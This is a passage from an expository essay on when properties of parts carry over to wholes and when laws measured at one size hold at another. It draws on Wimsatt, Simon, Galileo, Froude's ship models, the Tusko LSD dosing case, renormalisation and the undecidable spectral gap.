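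They conclude that a property carries over from the parts to the whole only if it is absolute and independent of structure. Green peas make a green tinful. Small peas may make a large helping, because "small" means something different for a pea and for a helping. Four triangles can form a larger triangle or a rectangle, depending on their arrangement. Sodium and chlorine are poisonous, but they combine to form table salt. Excellence is relative and depends on structure, so excellent players may not make an excellent team.

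Finocchiaro objects in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* that the two conditions are at best necessary for a property to carry over automatically from parts to whole. A property can meet both and still not carry over. For example, whether a part weighs fifty grams does not depend on where it sits in the machine or what people compare it with, yet a machine built from many fifty-gram parts does not weigh fifty grams. Gough and Daniel report a related worry from the logician Trudy Govier, who thinks even the inference from brown parts to a brown whole involves some luck, since the parts could have been related in a way that changed the result. One thin sheet of tinted glass is transparent, for instance, but a stack of a hundred may not be.

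These tests also leave out much of what people can infer from parts, because they cover only whether the whole has the same property as its parts. With a rule of combination, people can infer a different property. For example, someone who has four triangles and a drawing of how they fit together can conclude that they form a rectangle.

### Wimsatt's four conditions

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt looks instead at what happens to a property when someone changes how the parts fit together. In the simplest kind of whole, nothing happens. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, calls a property aggregative if it depends only on the amounts of the parts and not on their arrangement or interaction. He gives four conditions for this:

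- Swapping parts around, or replacing them with equivalent parts from elsewhere, leaves the property unchanged.
- Adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property, not its kind.
- Dividing the whole into groups of parts and putting the groups back together leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, does not meet the last condition, because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

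Mass meets all four conditions. Rearranging a pile of bricks doesn't change its mass. Adding a brick changes the amount of mass but not the kind of property it is. Weighing the bricks in batches gives the same total as weighing them all at once, and no brick makes another heavier. Mass is the only example on Wimsatt's list that he counts as truly aggregative, and he notes that even here physicists have replaced the conservation of mass with the conservation of mass and energy together. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately, because they released energy when they joined. For bricks the effect is far too small to measure.

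Volumes do not always add up. Half a litre of alcohol and half a litre of water make about 0.96 litres, because the molecules fit together more closely than they do in the separate liquids. Volume therefore fails the condition on helping and hindering. It meets the condition on swapping only within limits, since replacing some of the water with other water leaves the total unchanged, but replacing it with the same volume of alcohol does not. The other two conditions hold. Adding more liquid changes the volume but does not produce a different kind of property, and pouring the mixture into several jars and back again leaves the volume the same. Anyone who checked only these two conditions would wrongly expect a full litre.

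Amplifiers show that an aggregative property does not have to combine by addition. The gain of an amplifier is the size of its output divided by the size of its input. If someone connects four amplifiers in series, so that each feeds the next, and their gains are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the total gain is:

2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120

The order makes no difference to this product. A fifth amplifier with a gain of 2 raises the total to 240, which is still a gain. Grouping the amplifiers in pairs gives 6 × 20, which is also 120. The last condition seems to fail because each amplifier multiplies the effect of the others, but Wimsatt treats it as met, on the grounds that perceived loudness follows the exponent, as the decibel scale does. Gains that multiply in power add in decibels. A tenfold gain in power is 10 decibels and a hundredfold gain is 20, so the two in series give a thousandfold gain, or 30 decibels.

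Multiplying the gains of two connected amplifiers always gives their combined gain only if the amplifiers are ideal. Real amplifiers miss very faint signals and cannot fully amplify strong ones. Suppose one amplifier has a gain of 2 and a maximum output of 10 volts, and another has a gain of 10 and a maximum output of 100 volts. A 1-volt signal that goes through the first and then the second comes out at 20 volts. In the opposite order, the signal reaches 10 volts after the first step, and the amplifier with the 10-volt limit cannot raise it further, so the final output is 10 volts instead of 20.

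The example also depends on an unstated assumption that the amplifiers are connected in series, as they usually are. If some are connected in parallel, swapping two can change the total gain. Wimsatt thinks such mistakes are very common. Researchers find that a system is nearly aggregative under special conditions and later forget the conditions. They may also divide a system into whichever parts make its behaviour look most additive, and then regard those parts as the natural ones.

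### Wholes that depend on arrangement

A property that fails Wimsatt's conditions may still follow from the parts. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor do not oscillate on their own. When someone connects them in a loop and gives them a starting voltage, the current swings back and forth. If the resistance is small, the number of swings per second is very nearly:

frequency = 1 / (2π√(LC))

L is the inductance of the coil, which measures how strongly it resists changes in the current, and C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the capacitor stores per volt. With a coil of one thousandth of a henry and a capacitor of one millionth of a farad, the current swings back and forth about 5,000 times a second. An engineer can measure the coil and the capacitor separately and calculate this frequency before connecting them. This still counts as using a rule of combination, although the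 rule has to describe the loop as well as the parts.

In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt therefore separates two claims that philosophers often treat as one. The first is that a property depends on how the parts are organised, which is what most scientists mean when they call it emergent. The second is that nobody can explain the property from the parts. Only the first is true of the oscillator.

The biologist Richard Levins, whose work Wimsatt builds on, thought the method had a limit. In what he called a composed system, such as an electrical circuit, the parts respond in the same way inside the system as they do alone, so an engineer can study them in isolation and then work out the effect of the wiring. In an evolved system, such as an organism, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what the parts are. A part measured in isolation may then behave in ways it never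 does in the whole. A biologist may still find a rule of combination for such a system, but only by measuring the parts under the conditions they meet inside the whole.

### Simon's building

In most large systems, everything affects everything else to some extent. Herbert Simon argued in *The architecture of complexity* (1962) that these effects are often very unequal, so it can still be useful to study a part separately. He called a system nearly decomposable if it divides into subsystems whose parts interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the parts of other subsystems.

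His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later it is almost the same throughout each room, though one room may still be much warmer than another. After several days it is nearly the same throughout the building.

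A smaller building shows why this happens. Let rooms A and B have two cubicles each, and let each cubicle back onto one in the other room. Heat flows between cubicles in the same room at a rate r for each degree of difference, and through the wall at a much smaller rate e. The temperature of A's first cubicle then changes as follows:

change in a₁ per hour = r(a₂ − a₁) + e(b₁ − a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the temperatures of A's two cubicles, and b₁ is the temperature of the cubicle across the wall from the first. The other three cubicles have matching equations. Together, the four equations imply that the temperature difference between the cubicles in a room shrinks at a rate of about 2r, and the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks at a rate of 2e.

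Suppose r is 1, e is 0.01, A's cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees, and B's start at 16 and 14. After three hours, both cubicles in A are at about 24.7 degrees and both in B are at about 15.3. After ten days, all four are within a tenth of a degree of 20.

Over the first three hours, someone could ignore room B and predict that A would settle at 25 degrees, the average of 30 and 20. The error would be only 0.3 degrees, because very little heat gets through the wall in that time. Over ten days room B matters a great deal, but only through its average temperature. When one cubicle in a room warms the other, the first loses as much heat as the second gains, so the room's average stays the same. Only heat that passes through the wall can change that average, and once the cubicles have evened out, that flow depends only on the two rooms' averages. Simon concludes that after the first few hours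 one thermometer in each room is enough to describe the whole building. Physicists use a similar shortcut in mean-field theory, where they replace the many influences on a particle with their average.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, although very few imaginable systems would be nearly decomposable. The bonds between atoms in a molecule typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that often link molecules, so a chemist can treat molecules as separate units for many purposes. In a large organisation, people deal mostly with others in their own department. The price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others, and on broad averages such as the general price level. Simon admitted that the economy fits the pattern imperfectly, because household consumption is strongly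 linked to most industries.

Paul Cilliers, who wrote the introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, thinks that this is "a little optimistic". Links that cut across the subsystems are often nonlinear, so their effects are not proportional to their causes and are hard to predict. In Simon's building, doubling the temperature difference always doubles the heat flow. If one cubicle had a sprinkler that went off at 25 degrees, a little heat through the wall could set it off, and the room's average temperature would not show whether that was about to happen. So anyone studying a subsystem separately has to check for such thresholds as well as for weak links.

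### Where the rule comes from

The main objection to this view is that the parts do not supply the rule of combination. Broad gives the example of two taps that run into the same tank. Someone who has measured how much water each tap delivers by itself still cannot be sure how much they deliver together. If both draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, each may run as before, but the water will change in volume as it mixes, so the total will not equal the sum of the two separate amounts.

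Even Mill's best case depends on experience. A body that moves at 3 miles an hour in one direction and 4 miles an hour at right angles to it travels at 5 miles an hour, not 7. Broad points out that the speed of 5 does not literally contain the other two as parts. Experiments showed that motions combine this way, and nobody could have deduced it by studying each force separately.

Whenever people seem to predict a whole from its parts alone, he says, they are using a "suppressed premise" so familiar that they no longer notice it. They have examined other wholes, found a law that connects the behaviour of those wholes with that of their parts, and assumed that the new whole obeys it too. This seems to concede much of the argument to Hume. If people can learn the rule only from wholes, they need experience of wholes before they can infer anything from the parts, and Philo's complaint was that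 nobody has any experience of universes being formed.

The reply is that people can learn the rule from other wholes, without having observed the one they want to know about. Broad himself accepted this for mechanics. Investigators have confirmed the law for combining forces in wholes that differ greatly in their materials, complexity and structure, so an engineer takes little risk in applying it to a new kind of machine. Broad thought the reply failed in chemistry, because a chemist had to study silver chloride itself to learn its properties, and studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would not be enough.

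Broad was right to add "so far as we know" when he said that no general law of chemical composition existed. In 1927, two years after his book appeared, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new theory of quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bind. Chemists can now compute many properties of molecules that nobody has yet made. Physicists had developed the theory largely by studying single atoms, but it also applied to molecules, much as Mill had hoped that laws found in simple combinations would hold in more complex ones. So the lack of a known rule at one time is weak evidence that none exists. However, exact calculations soon become unmanageable as the number of electrons grows, so chemists have to use approximations and check them against molecules they have measured. The physicist Philip Anderson later argued that knowing the elementary laws does not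 enable anyone to reconstruct the world from them.

How far someone can trust a rule of combination depends on the wholes they learned it from, and above all on whether the new whole involves a kind of interaction that those did not. A plumber who had tested hundreds of pairs of cold taps, each tap on its own pipe, would have excellent evidence that the volumes add. But those tests would not show whether the volumes still add when two taps share a pipe.

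## The view that a law measured at one size can be carried to another

A rule of combination that works for one whole may fail for another made of the same parts in the same proportions, because the second is larger. Galileo investigated why in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue between three friends. Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling* reproduces the opening pages, in which the friends discuss what an old workman at the Venetian shipyard told them. He said that a big vessel needs heavier scaffolding at its launch than a small one because the big vessel may break under its own weight, and that in such matters one "cannot argue from the small to the large".

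In Galileo's dialogue, Sagredo thinks it is a popular error to believe that a large machine can be less sturdy than a small one with the same proportions. He argues that mechanics rests on geometry, and a large circle has the same properties as a small one, so the two machines should be equally sturdy. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, replies that some machines, such as clocks, work better when they are larger, but that a larger machine of the same material and shape is always weaker for its size. He says this would be true even if the material had no flaws, because a machine is made of matter, which has weight, and a circle is not.

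### A bone ten times as long

Suppose a giant is ten times as large as a man in every dimension, including his leg bones. As with Kulibin's bridge, weight increases a thousandfold but cross-section only a hundredfold, so each square centimetre of bone carries ten times the usual load. To keep the load normal, the giant's leg bone would need a thousand times the cross-section of a man's, making it about 32 times as thick but only ten times as long.

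The extra bone also has weight. Suppose the man weighs 70 kilograms, of which 10 are bone. The giant has 60,000 kilograms of flesh. If his bones are ten times as long as the man's and have A times the cross-section, they weigh 100 × A kilograms but can support only 70 × A kilograms at normal stress. Any thickening therefore adds more weight than it can support, so no thickness is enough. This crude calculation treats the skeleton as a single column, but it shows why Galileo thought that a giant would need a harder material for his bones or would have to be weaker than a man.

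Size matters even more for a rod that sticks out from a wall. Galileo proved that its resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness, while the turning effect of its own weight grows with the square of its thickness times the square of its length. If a rod that can only just hold itself up is made ten times as long, it must therefore be made a hundred times as thick. He also proved that, among rods of the same shape and material, only one size is on the point of breaking under its own weight, so that all larger rods break and all smaller ones can carry some extra weight.

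Simplicio, the third friend, objects that whales are far bigger than elephants and yet hold together. Salviati answers that water supports them, and he agrees with Sagredo that a whale pulled ashore would probably be crushed by its own weight. Whether a large animal collapses therefore depends on the ratio between the load on its bones and the load that would break them, and this ratio is different in water.

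### Ratios that decide what transfers

Later in the book Sagredo does argue from the small to the large, and Salviati approves. Sterrett describes the passage in *Physically Similar Systems*. Sagredo wants to know the length of a string that hangs from somewhere too high to see. He ties a weight to it and sets it swinging, while a friend counts the swings of a thread one braccio long (about an arm's length). The thread swings 240 times while the string swings 20 times. A pendulum's length is proportional to the square of the time it takes to swing, and each swing of the string takes 12 times as long as a swing of the thread, so the string must be 12 × 12, or 144, braccia long.

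Dimensional analysis explains why a law measured at one size can be carried to another. Both sides of an equation must have the same units, since a time cannot equal a length. Suppose the time T a pendulum takes to swing there and back depends only on its length l, the acceleration of gravity g and the mass m of the bob. The only combination of these whose units cancel is T²g/l, or a power of it. Mass cannot appear because no other quantity has kilograms to cancel it. T²g/l must therefore be the same number for every pendulum, about 39.5 for small swings. Someone can find that number by timing one short pendulum and then use it for a pendulum of any length.

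The physicist Edgar Buckingham gave the general rule in 1914. If a law relates n quantities, and k independent units such as the metre, the kilogram and the second are enough to measure them all, then one can rewrite the law as a relation between n − k dimensionless ratios:

Π₁ = f(Π₂, Π₃, …)

For the pendulum, n is 4 and k is 3, so there is only one ratio and it must be constant. In harder problems there are several ratios and there may be no known way to calculate the function f, but an experimenter can use a model instead. If Π₂, Π₃ and the rest have the same values in the model as in the full-size system, Π₁ must also be the same in both, and the experimenter can measure it on the model. Buckingham called such systems "physically similar". He often pointed out that others had proved versions of the theorem before him, and Sterrett considers his account of similar systems a more important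 contribution than the theorem.

A good test of the idea is to compare two very different systems with equal ratios. For a fluid in a smooth pipe, the ratio that matters is the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity:

Reynolds number = vL / ν

The Reynolds number is vL/ν, where v is the speed of the flow, L is the width of the pipe, and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly, 2011) compares two sets of friction measurements. A Princeton team used compressed air in a 34-metre pipe that weighed about 25 tons. A team in Oregon used several gases and liquid helium in a tube 28 centimetres long that weighed about an ounce. At equal Reynolds numbers, the results agreed to within about 2 per cent.

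### Froude's ship models

Ships are more difficult because a hull meets two main kinds of resistance, one from pushing up waves and the other from water rubbing against its sides, and these depend on different ratios. Around 1870 the shipbuilder John Scott Russell predicted that experiments with small models would give the engineer William Froude great pleasure but have little to do with real ships.

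Gravity governs the waves, so the ratio that matters for them combines speed, length and gravity:

Froude number = v / √(gL)

Suppose a ship 100 metres long travels at 20 knots, and a 1:25 model of it is 4 metres long. The model has the same Froude number as the ship when it is towed at 4 knots, which is the ship's speed divided by √25. It then makes the same pattern of waves as the ship at one twenty-fifth of the size. For a given Froude number, wave resistance is proportional to speed squared times length squared. The ship's wave resistance is therefore 25 × 625, or 15,625, times the model's, if both are in the same kind of water.

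For friction to scale correctly, the model and the ship would also need the same Reynolds number. The model is 25 times shorter than the ship, so in water it would have to go 25 times faster, at 500 knots. A different liquid could allow both ratios to match at 4 knots, but its viscosity divided by its density would have to be 1/125 of water's, and no practical liquid comes close.

Froude therefore dealt with friction separately. He towed thin planks of various lengths and surfaces edge-on, so that they made hardly any waves, and measured the friction on each. Suppose a model ship's resistance is 50 newtons, of which friction accounts for 30, judging by the plank measurements. The other 20 newtons come mainly from waves, so Froude would multiply them by 15,625 to get 312,500 newtons for the ship. He would then calculate the ship's friction from the plank results. It might be about 230,000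 newtons, since friction per square metre increases more slowly than the simple rule implies. The total is about 540,000 newtons. Multiplying the original 50 newtons by 15,625 would have given 781,000, which is over 40 per cent too high.

This method assumes that the two kinds of resistance simply add, as in Mill's composition of causes, and that a hull has the same friction as a plank of equal length and area. In 1871 Froude tested it on HMS Greyhound, a wooden sloop about 172 feet long. HMS Active towed Greyhound from a long boom, which kept it clear of Active's wake, while an instrument recorded the pull on the rope. Greyhound's resistance increased with speed much as he had calculated from a one-sixteenth scale model. It was somewhat higher than expected for a smooth hull, and he attributed the difference to the roughness of the old copper sheathing. Since he chose the figure for roughness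 after the trial, the result is weaker evidence for his treatment of friction. But roughness alone could not explain the steep rise in resistance at higher speeds, where waves matter most, and he had predicted that rise from the model.

### Ratios that experimenters cannot reach

A deeply submerged submarine makes almost no waves, so friction is easier to study on its own, but the Reynolds number may still be hard to match. Bolster and colleagues consider a 110-metre submarine moving at 20 knots, with a Reynolds number of about 1.1 billion. The number for a six-metre model towed at 10 knots is about a thirty-sixth of that, so the model would be a poor guide to turbulence. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have reached about a billion by filling a wind tunnel with very cold gas, which is denser and less viscous than warm air. But air compresses much more easily than water, so the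 gas must flow well below the speed of sound to behave as water would.

When nobody can match a ratio, researchers may extend a measured trend beyond the range of their experiments. This is riskier, as measurements of heat flow through a fluid warmed from below show. The heat flow depends on the Rayleigh number, which increases with the temperature difference and the depth of the fluid. The Oregon laboratory found that the heat flow was proportional to the Rayleigh number to the power 0.31 over 11 orders of magnitude. A group in Grenoble with almost identical equipment found that the exponent changed to 0.39 at a Rayleigh number of about 2 × 10¹¹. Later measurements supported the Oregon result, but by 2011 researchers still had not agreed about the highest Rayleigh numbers.

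The Grenoble and Oregon trends are close together on a laboratory graph. But researchers estimate that the Rayleigh number in the earth's liquid core is about 7 × 10²⁴, and if nothing else changed over that range, the Grenoble trend would give about 12 times as much heat flow there as the Oregon one. People who extend scaling laws for language models beyond the sizes they have measured take a similar risk.

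### The elephant dose

Male elephants go through periods of aggression called musth. In 1962 the psychiatrists Louis Jolyon West and Chester Pierce and the zoo veterinarian Warren Thomas used LSD to try to produce this state in Tusko, an elephant of just under three tonnes in Oklahoma City. They reported the result in *Lysergic acid diethylamide* (1962). Whitfield explains their choice of dose in *In the Beat of a Heart* (2006). A total of about 0.1 milligrams is enough to make a person delirious for hours, but cats and monkeys need at least ten times as much as people per kilogram of body weight. The researchers chose 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or 297 milligrams in total, and thought it unlikely to have much effect.

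Tusko collapsed five minutes after the injection and went into a prolonged seizure. The researchers gave him two other drugs to stop it, but he died 1 hour and 40 minutes after receiving the LSD.

Many later writers blamed the choice to set the dose in proportion to body mass. Larger animals have slower metabolisms for their size, so they tend to break down drugs more slowly. The biologist Max Kleiber proposed that an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to its mass to the power 3/4. By this rule, an elephant that weighs about 1,140 times as much as a cat would use energy only about 200 times as fast. If the right dose is proportional to metabolic rate, the elephant's dose should also be about 200 times the cat's.

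The physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen compared several ways to set the dose, in a passage that Healthcare Economist's *How much LSD should you give an elephant* (2020) quotes. The following doses use his starting figures and Tusko's weight:

| Starting from | Scaled by mass | Scaled by mass to the power 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| A cat of 2.6 kg given 0.26 mg | 297 mg | about 51 mg |
| A person of 70 kg given 0.2 mg | about 8 mg | about 3 mg |

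Schmidt-Nielsen's own cat-based dose, adjusted for metabolism, was 80 milligrams. He also calculated a dose of only 0.4 milligrams from the relative sizes of human and elephant brains. Biologists still disagree about whether to use a power of 3/4 or 2/3 when converting doses, according to *Light, Water, and Melatonin*. With 2/3, the cat-based dose falls to about 28 milligrams.

Basing the elephant's dose of LSD on a cat's dose rather than a person's raises it about 35 times if the researcher scales by mass. Scaling the cat's dose by mass to the power 3/4 instead lowers the elephant's dose only about sixfold. The larger source of error was therefore the assumption that elephants were as resistant to LSD as cats. The power of 3/4 may help to allow for how quickly an animal breaks the drug down, but not for how strongly its brain responds.

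Other species also differ by far more than their sizes would suggest. *Hofmann vs. Paracelsus* (Henríquez-Hernández, Rojas-Hernández and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dose that kills half the animals tested is 50 to 60 milligrams per kilogram for mice but only 0.3 for rabbits. A rabbit weighs perhaps a hundred times as much as a mouse, so by Kleiber's rule its dose per kilogram should be about three times lower, but it is more than 150 times lower.

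The LSD may not have killed Tusko. The researchers also gave him 2,800 milligrams of the sedative promazine and an unstated amount of the barbiturate pentobarbital, and Erowid's *LSD Related Death of an Elephant* (2002) records speculation that the promazine killed him. *LSD-induced effects in elephants* (Siegel, 1984) reports that two other elephants survived doses of up to 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, the same as Tusko's. Two survivors do not prove that this dose is safe for every elephant, but they make it less certain that LSD was the cause. The reasoning behind the dose was poor whatever killed him, because the researchers had no evidence that elephants respond to LSD as cats do.

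### Why fluids and magnets share a law

Sometimes a law carries over between systems that differ in almost every detail, because the details have hardly any effect at large scales. Physicists call this universality. They observe it near a critical point, where two forms of a substance become indistinguishable. If someone heats water in a strong sealed container, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at 374 degrees Celsius there is no difference between them. Just below this critical temperature, T_c, the difference follows a simple law:

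density difference ∝ (T_c − T)^β

The exponent β is about 0.33, and it is the same for carbon dioxide, even though its critical temperature is only 31°C. In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight substances, including neon and methane. When he divided each substance's temperatures and densities by their values at its critical point, the measurements fell on almost the same curve. More surprisingly, the law also holds for magnets whose atoms can point only up or down. Their magnetism disappears on heating with the same exponent.

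Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson explained this with a method called the renormalisation group. A magnet can be modelled as a three-dimensional grid of arrows, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring arrows tend to line up, while heat flips them at random. The method divides the grid into blocks two arrows wide and replaces the eight arrows in each block with a single arrow that points the way most of them do, using a coin toss to settle ties. This produces a coarser grid, whose arrows influence one another slightly differently. The method then repeats these steps on each new grid.

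Near the critical point, most details of how the original arrows influenced one another fade as the blocks grow. Physicists calculate that even the slowest to fade keeps about 56 per cent of its strength each time the width of the blocks doubles. After ten doublings, when a block is about a thousand atoms wide, about 0.3 per cent is left. But the effect of any small difference between the magnet's temperature and the critical temperature roughly triples with each doubling.

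This growth determines the exponents. Let ξ be the typical width of a patch in which the arrows tend to agree. Each time the blocks double in width, ξ halves when counted in blocks, while the temperature difference triples. This gives:

ξ ∝ (temperature difference)^(−ln 2 / ln 3), or roughly (temperature difference)^(−0.63)

The same numbers apply to a fluid, because one can divide it into small cells and mark each as dense or sparse instead of up or down.

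Some details still matter. In a film one atom thick, β is 1/8 instead of about 0.33, and it is about 0.37 in a solid magnet whose atoms can point in any direction. The critical temperature depends on the particular atoms and the forces between them, so someone who has studied carbon dioxide can predict a magnet's exponent but not the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. Universality also holds only close to the critical point. The transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, which matters to people who think large wholes have properties of their own.

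### Knowing which quantities matter

Froude could apply a result from a small hull to a large one because he had matched the ratio that governs waves. Physicists can use an exponent from a fluid to describe a magnet because they have evidence that the differences between them fade at large scales. Without either of these grounds, a result at one size is weak evidence about another. Both seem to require the investigator to know already which quantities matter. The first step of dimensional analysis in Sonin's textbook (2001) is to identify the independent variables, and the method cannot reveal that one is missing.

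Bolster and colleagues give an example in which the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. They want to find the angle by which the sun's gravity bends a ray of light. They begin with the sun's mass m and the ray's closest distance r, but no combination of these is dimensionless, as an angle must be. They therefore add the strength of gravity G and the speed of light c, which seem sensible for a problem about gravity and light, and find that the angle should be proportional to Gm/(rc²). A person who knew nothing about gravity would have had no reason to add G. Dimensional analysis also doesn't give the number in front, which is 2 in Newton's theory and 4 in Einstein's, and measurements were needed to show that Einstein was right.

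Experiments can sometimes reveal a missing variable. If waves were the only source of resistance, models of different sizes towed at the same Froude number would all have the same resistance in proportion to their weight. Smaller models have proportionally more, so even an experimenter who didn't know about viscosity could tell that something else matters. But this test may not reveal a quantity that becomes important only in ships larger or faster than any model.

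Charles Parsons met this problem in 1894 with the Turbinia, a turbine-driven boat about 100 feet long. He had tested models of its hull, but at first the boat reached only about 20 knots, much less than he had hoped. The propeller turned so fast that the pressure near its blades fell low enough for the water to boil, and the bubbles of vapour reduced its thrust. A 1:25 model at the same Froude number would not have shown this, because the pressure changes around its propeller would be 25 times smaller while the air pressure on the water would be the same as at sea. Once Parsons understood that air pressure mattered, he built a small tank in which he could lower it, and reproduced the fault there with a two-inch propeller.

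## The view that large wholes have properties of their own

Parsons could study the Turbinia's fault on a small scale. Some physicists and philosophers think that other properties of large wholes have no small version and can't be discovered by studying the parts. The best-known defence of this view is by Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Laboratories who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on magnetic and disordered materials.

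In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepts that everything, including minds and bodies, obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that this gives anyone "the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". He was answering colleagues who thought that only particle physicists and a few others did fundamental research, while everyone else merely applied the results. Anderson arranges the sciences in a hierarchy, with chemistry above the physics of large collections of particles, molecular biology above chemistry, and so on up to psychology and the social sciences. The things each science studies obey the laws of the science below it, but each science also needs its own concepts, and he thinks that finding them takes just as much creativity. He does not claim that new forces appear at larger sizes, since quantum theory and electromagnetism cover nearly all his examples.

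### From ammonia to crystals

An ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen has a negative charge and the hydrogens a positive one, so the molecule's two ends have opposite charges. This puzzled Anderson as a student, because his professor was then proving that nothing could have such an imbalance. The laws of physics are the same for a pyramid that points up as for one that points down, so a state that never changes cannot favour either direction.

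The pyramid does change, because the nitrogen can pass through the triangle by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. This turns the molecule inside out about 30 billion times a second. The only unchanging state is an equal mixture of the two pyramids, which has no imbalance.

Anderson says that hydrogen phosphide, a larger molecule with the same shape as ammonia, inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate. Spectroscopists had still not detected this inversion by 2016, so the true rate is probably much lower. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride inverting. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, stays left-handed or right-handed, and living things make only one of the two forms. In some crystals, every cell of the lattice has a positive and a negative end. The reversed crystal would have the same energy, but a large crystal would not reverse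 itself even in the age of the universe. Physicists call this broken symmetry because the crystal has a direction although the laws of physics favour neither one.

The molecules in this sequence differ only in degree. For a simple barrier, the rate of tunnelling is roughly proportional to:

e^(−w√(2mV)/ħ)

Here w is the width of the barrier, V is its height above the particle's energy, m is the mass that has to move, and ħ is a constant of quantum theory. If the exponent is −10, this factor is about 1 in 22,000. At −20 it is about 1 in 485 million, and at −100 it is about 1 in 3 × 10⁴³. The same smooth formula therefore describes both a molecule that inverts billions of times a second and one that in practice never does.

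Anderson could accept this, because his point is about how anyone would come up with the calculation. He challenges his readers to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without first imagining the pyramid, a shape that no unchanging state of the molecule has. Chemists still usually begin such calculations by holding the nuclei in a fixed arrangement, so they start from the pyramid.

Anderson also points to superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold. Physicists had every law they needed for about 30 years before anyone explained superconductivity. The delay is good evidence that the explanation was hard to find. But the theory that John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957 used only known laws, so superconductivity is not an example of a property that is impossible to derive. Anderson concludes that building up from the parts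 is "all but impossible", while analysing a whole already observed is often fruitful.

### Phase transitions

Ice melts at 0°C, but a single water molecule has no melting point and is neither solid nor liquid. Melting is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a large collection of particles when the temperature or some other condition crosses a particular value. Iron loses its magnetism in another phase transition, at 770°C.

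The grid of up and down arrows that physicists use to model a magnet shows how this can happen. If each arrow responds only to the average of all the others, the average direction m, which runs from −1 for all down to 1 for all up, must satisfy:

m = tanh(T_c m / T)

T is the absolute temperature, T_c is the critical temperature, and tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and 1. Above T_c the only solution is m = 0, so the magnetism vanishes. At 80 per cent of T_c there are two stable solutions, 0.71 and −0.71. The equation is the same for up and down, but an actual magnet has to be in one state or the other. This approximation gets some details wrong (it puts the exponent β at 1/2 instead of about 0.33), but it shows how a collection can have a critical temperature that no single arrow has.

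Strictly speaking, only an infinite magnet has a sharp transition. Physicists calculate a magnet's average properties from a sum with one term for each arrangement of its arrows:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

E is the energy of the arrangement and k is a constant. Every term changes smoothly with temperature, so the sum of a finite number of terms does too. Anderson makes a similar point about atomic nuclei, some of which are elongated like an American football. A few particles whirling round one another have no exact shape. He says that deriving the shape from the fundamental laws would require solving a problem with infinitely many particles and then applying the answer to a finite nucleus.

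It is doubtful how much results about infinite systems matter for real wholes, which are all finite. In *Less is Different* (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argues that the striking behaviour of infinite systems already appears, slightly blurred, in large finite ones, where physicists can derive it. A litre of water has about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and the blurring of its freezing point is far too slight to measure. On this account, infinity is a convenient approximation, and a collection of molecules gradually acquires a freezing point as it grows.

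### An energy gap that no algorithm can always find

A stronger challenge to judging a whole by its parts comes from mathematics. The spectral gap of a quantum material is the energy needed to move it from its lowest-energy state to the next. Physicists call a material gapped if the gap stays above some fixed positive value however large the material becomes, and gapless if the possible energies crowd together just above the lowest one. In a gapped material, conditions at one point depend little on conditions far away.

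Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no algorithm can decide, for every material, whether it has a spectral gap. Each material they consider is a square grid of identical particles that interact only with their nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere. At most three finite tables of numbers specify the material completely, so someone who has them knows everything about the parts and how they combine.

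The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code, then runs for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever", so either answer would be wrong.

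For each whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues designed a material whose lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer running on input n. The material has a gap of at least 1, in units where the strongest interaction is 1, if the computer ever halts, and is gapless if it never does. Anyone who could always tell from the tables whether a material has a gap could therefore solve the halting problem.

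The particles form a pattern of squares of many sizes, and one edge of each square holds a record of the computation, as far as it gets in that space. If the computer halts after a million steps, the small squares contain no trace of the halt. Each square large enough to include it adds a little energy, and a bigger grid has more such squares, so eventually the gap opens. The material looks gapless up to some size and then suddenly has a gap of 1. No algorithm can calculate that size for every n, so any general method of extrapolating from finite samples must fail for some of these materials.

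The theorem does not rule out finding the answer in particular cases. A computer with enough time could calculate the gap of any finite grid, and someone may find a proof for a particular infinite one. But Cubitt and colleagues also showed that, for some individual materials, no one can prove from the axioms of mathematics whether there is a gap.

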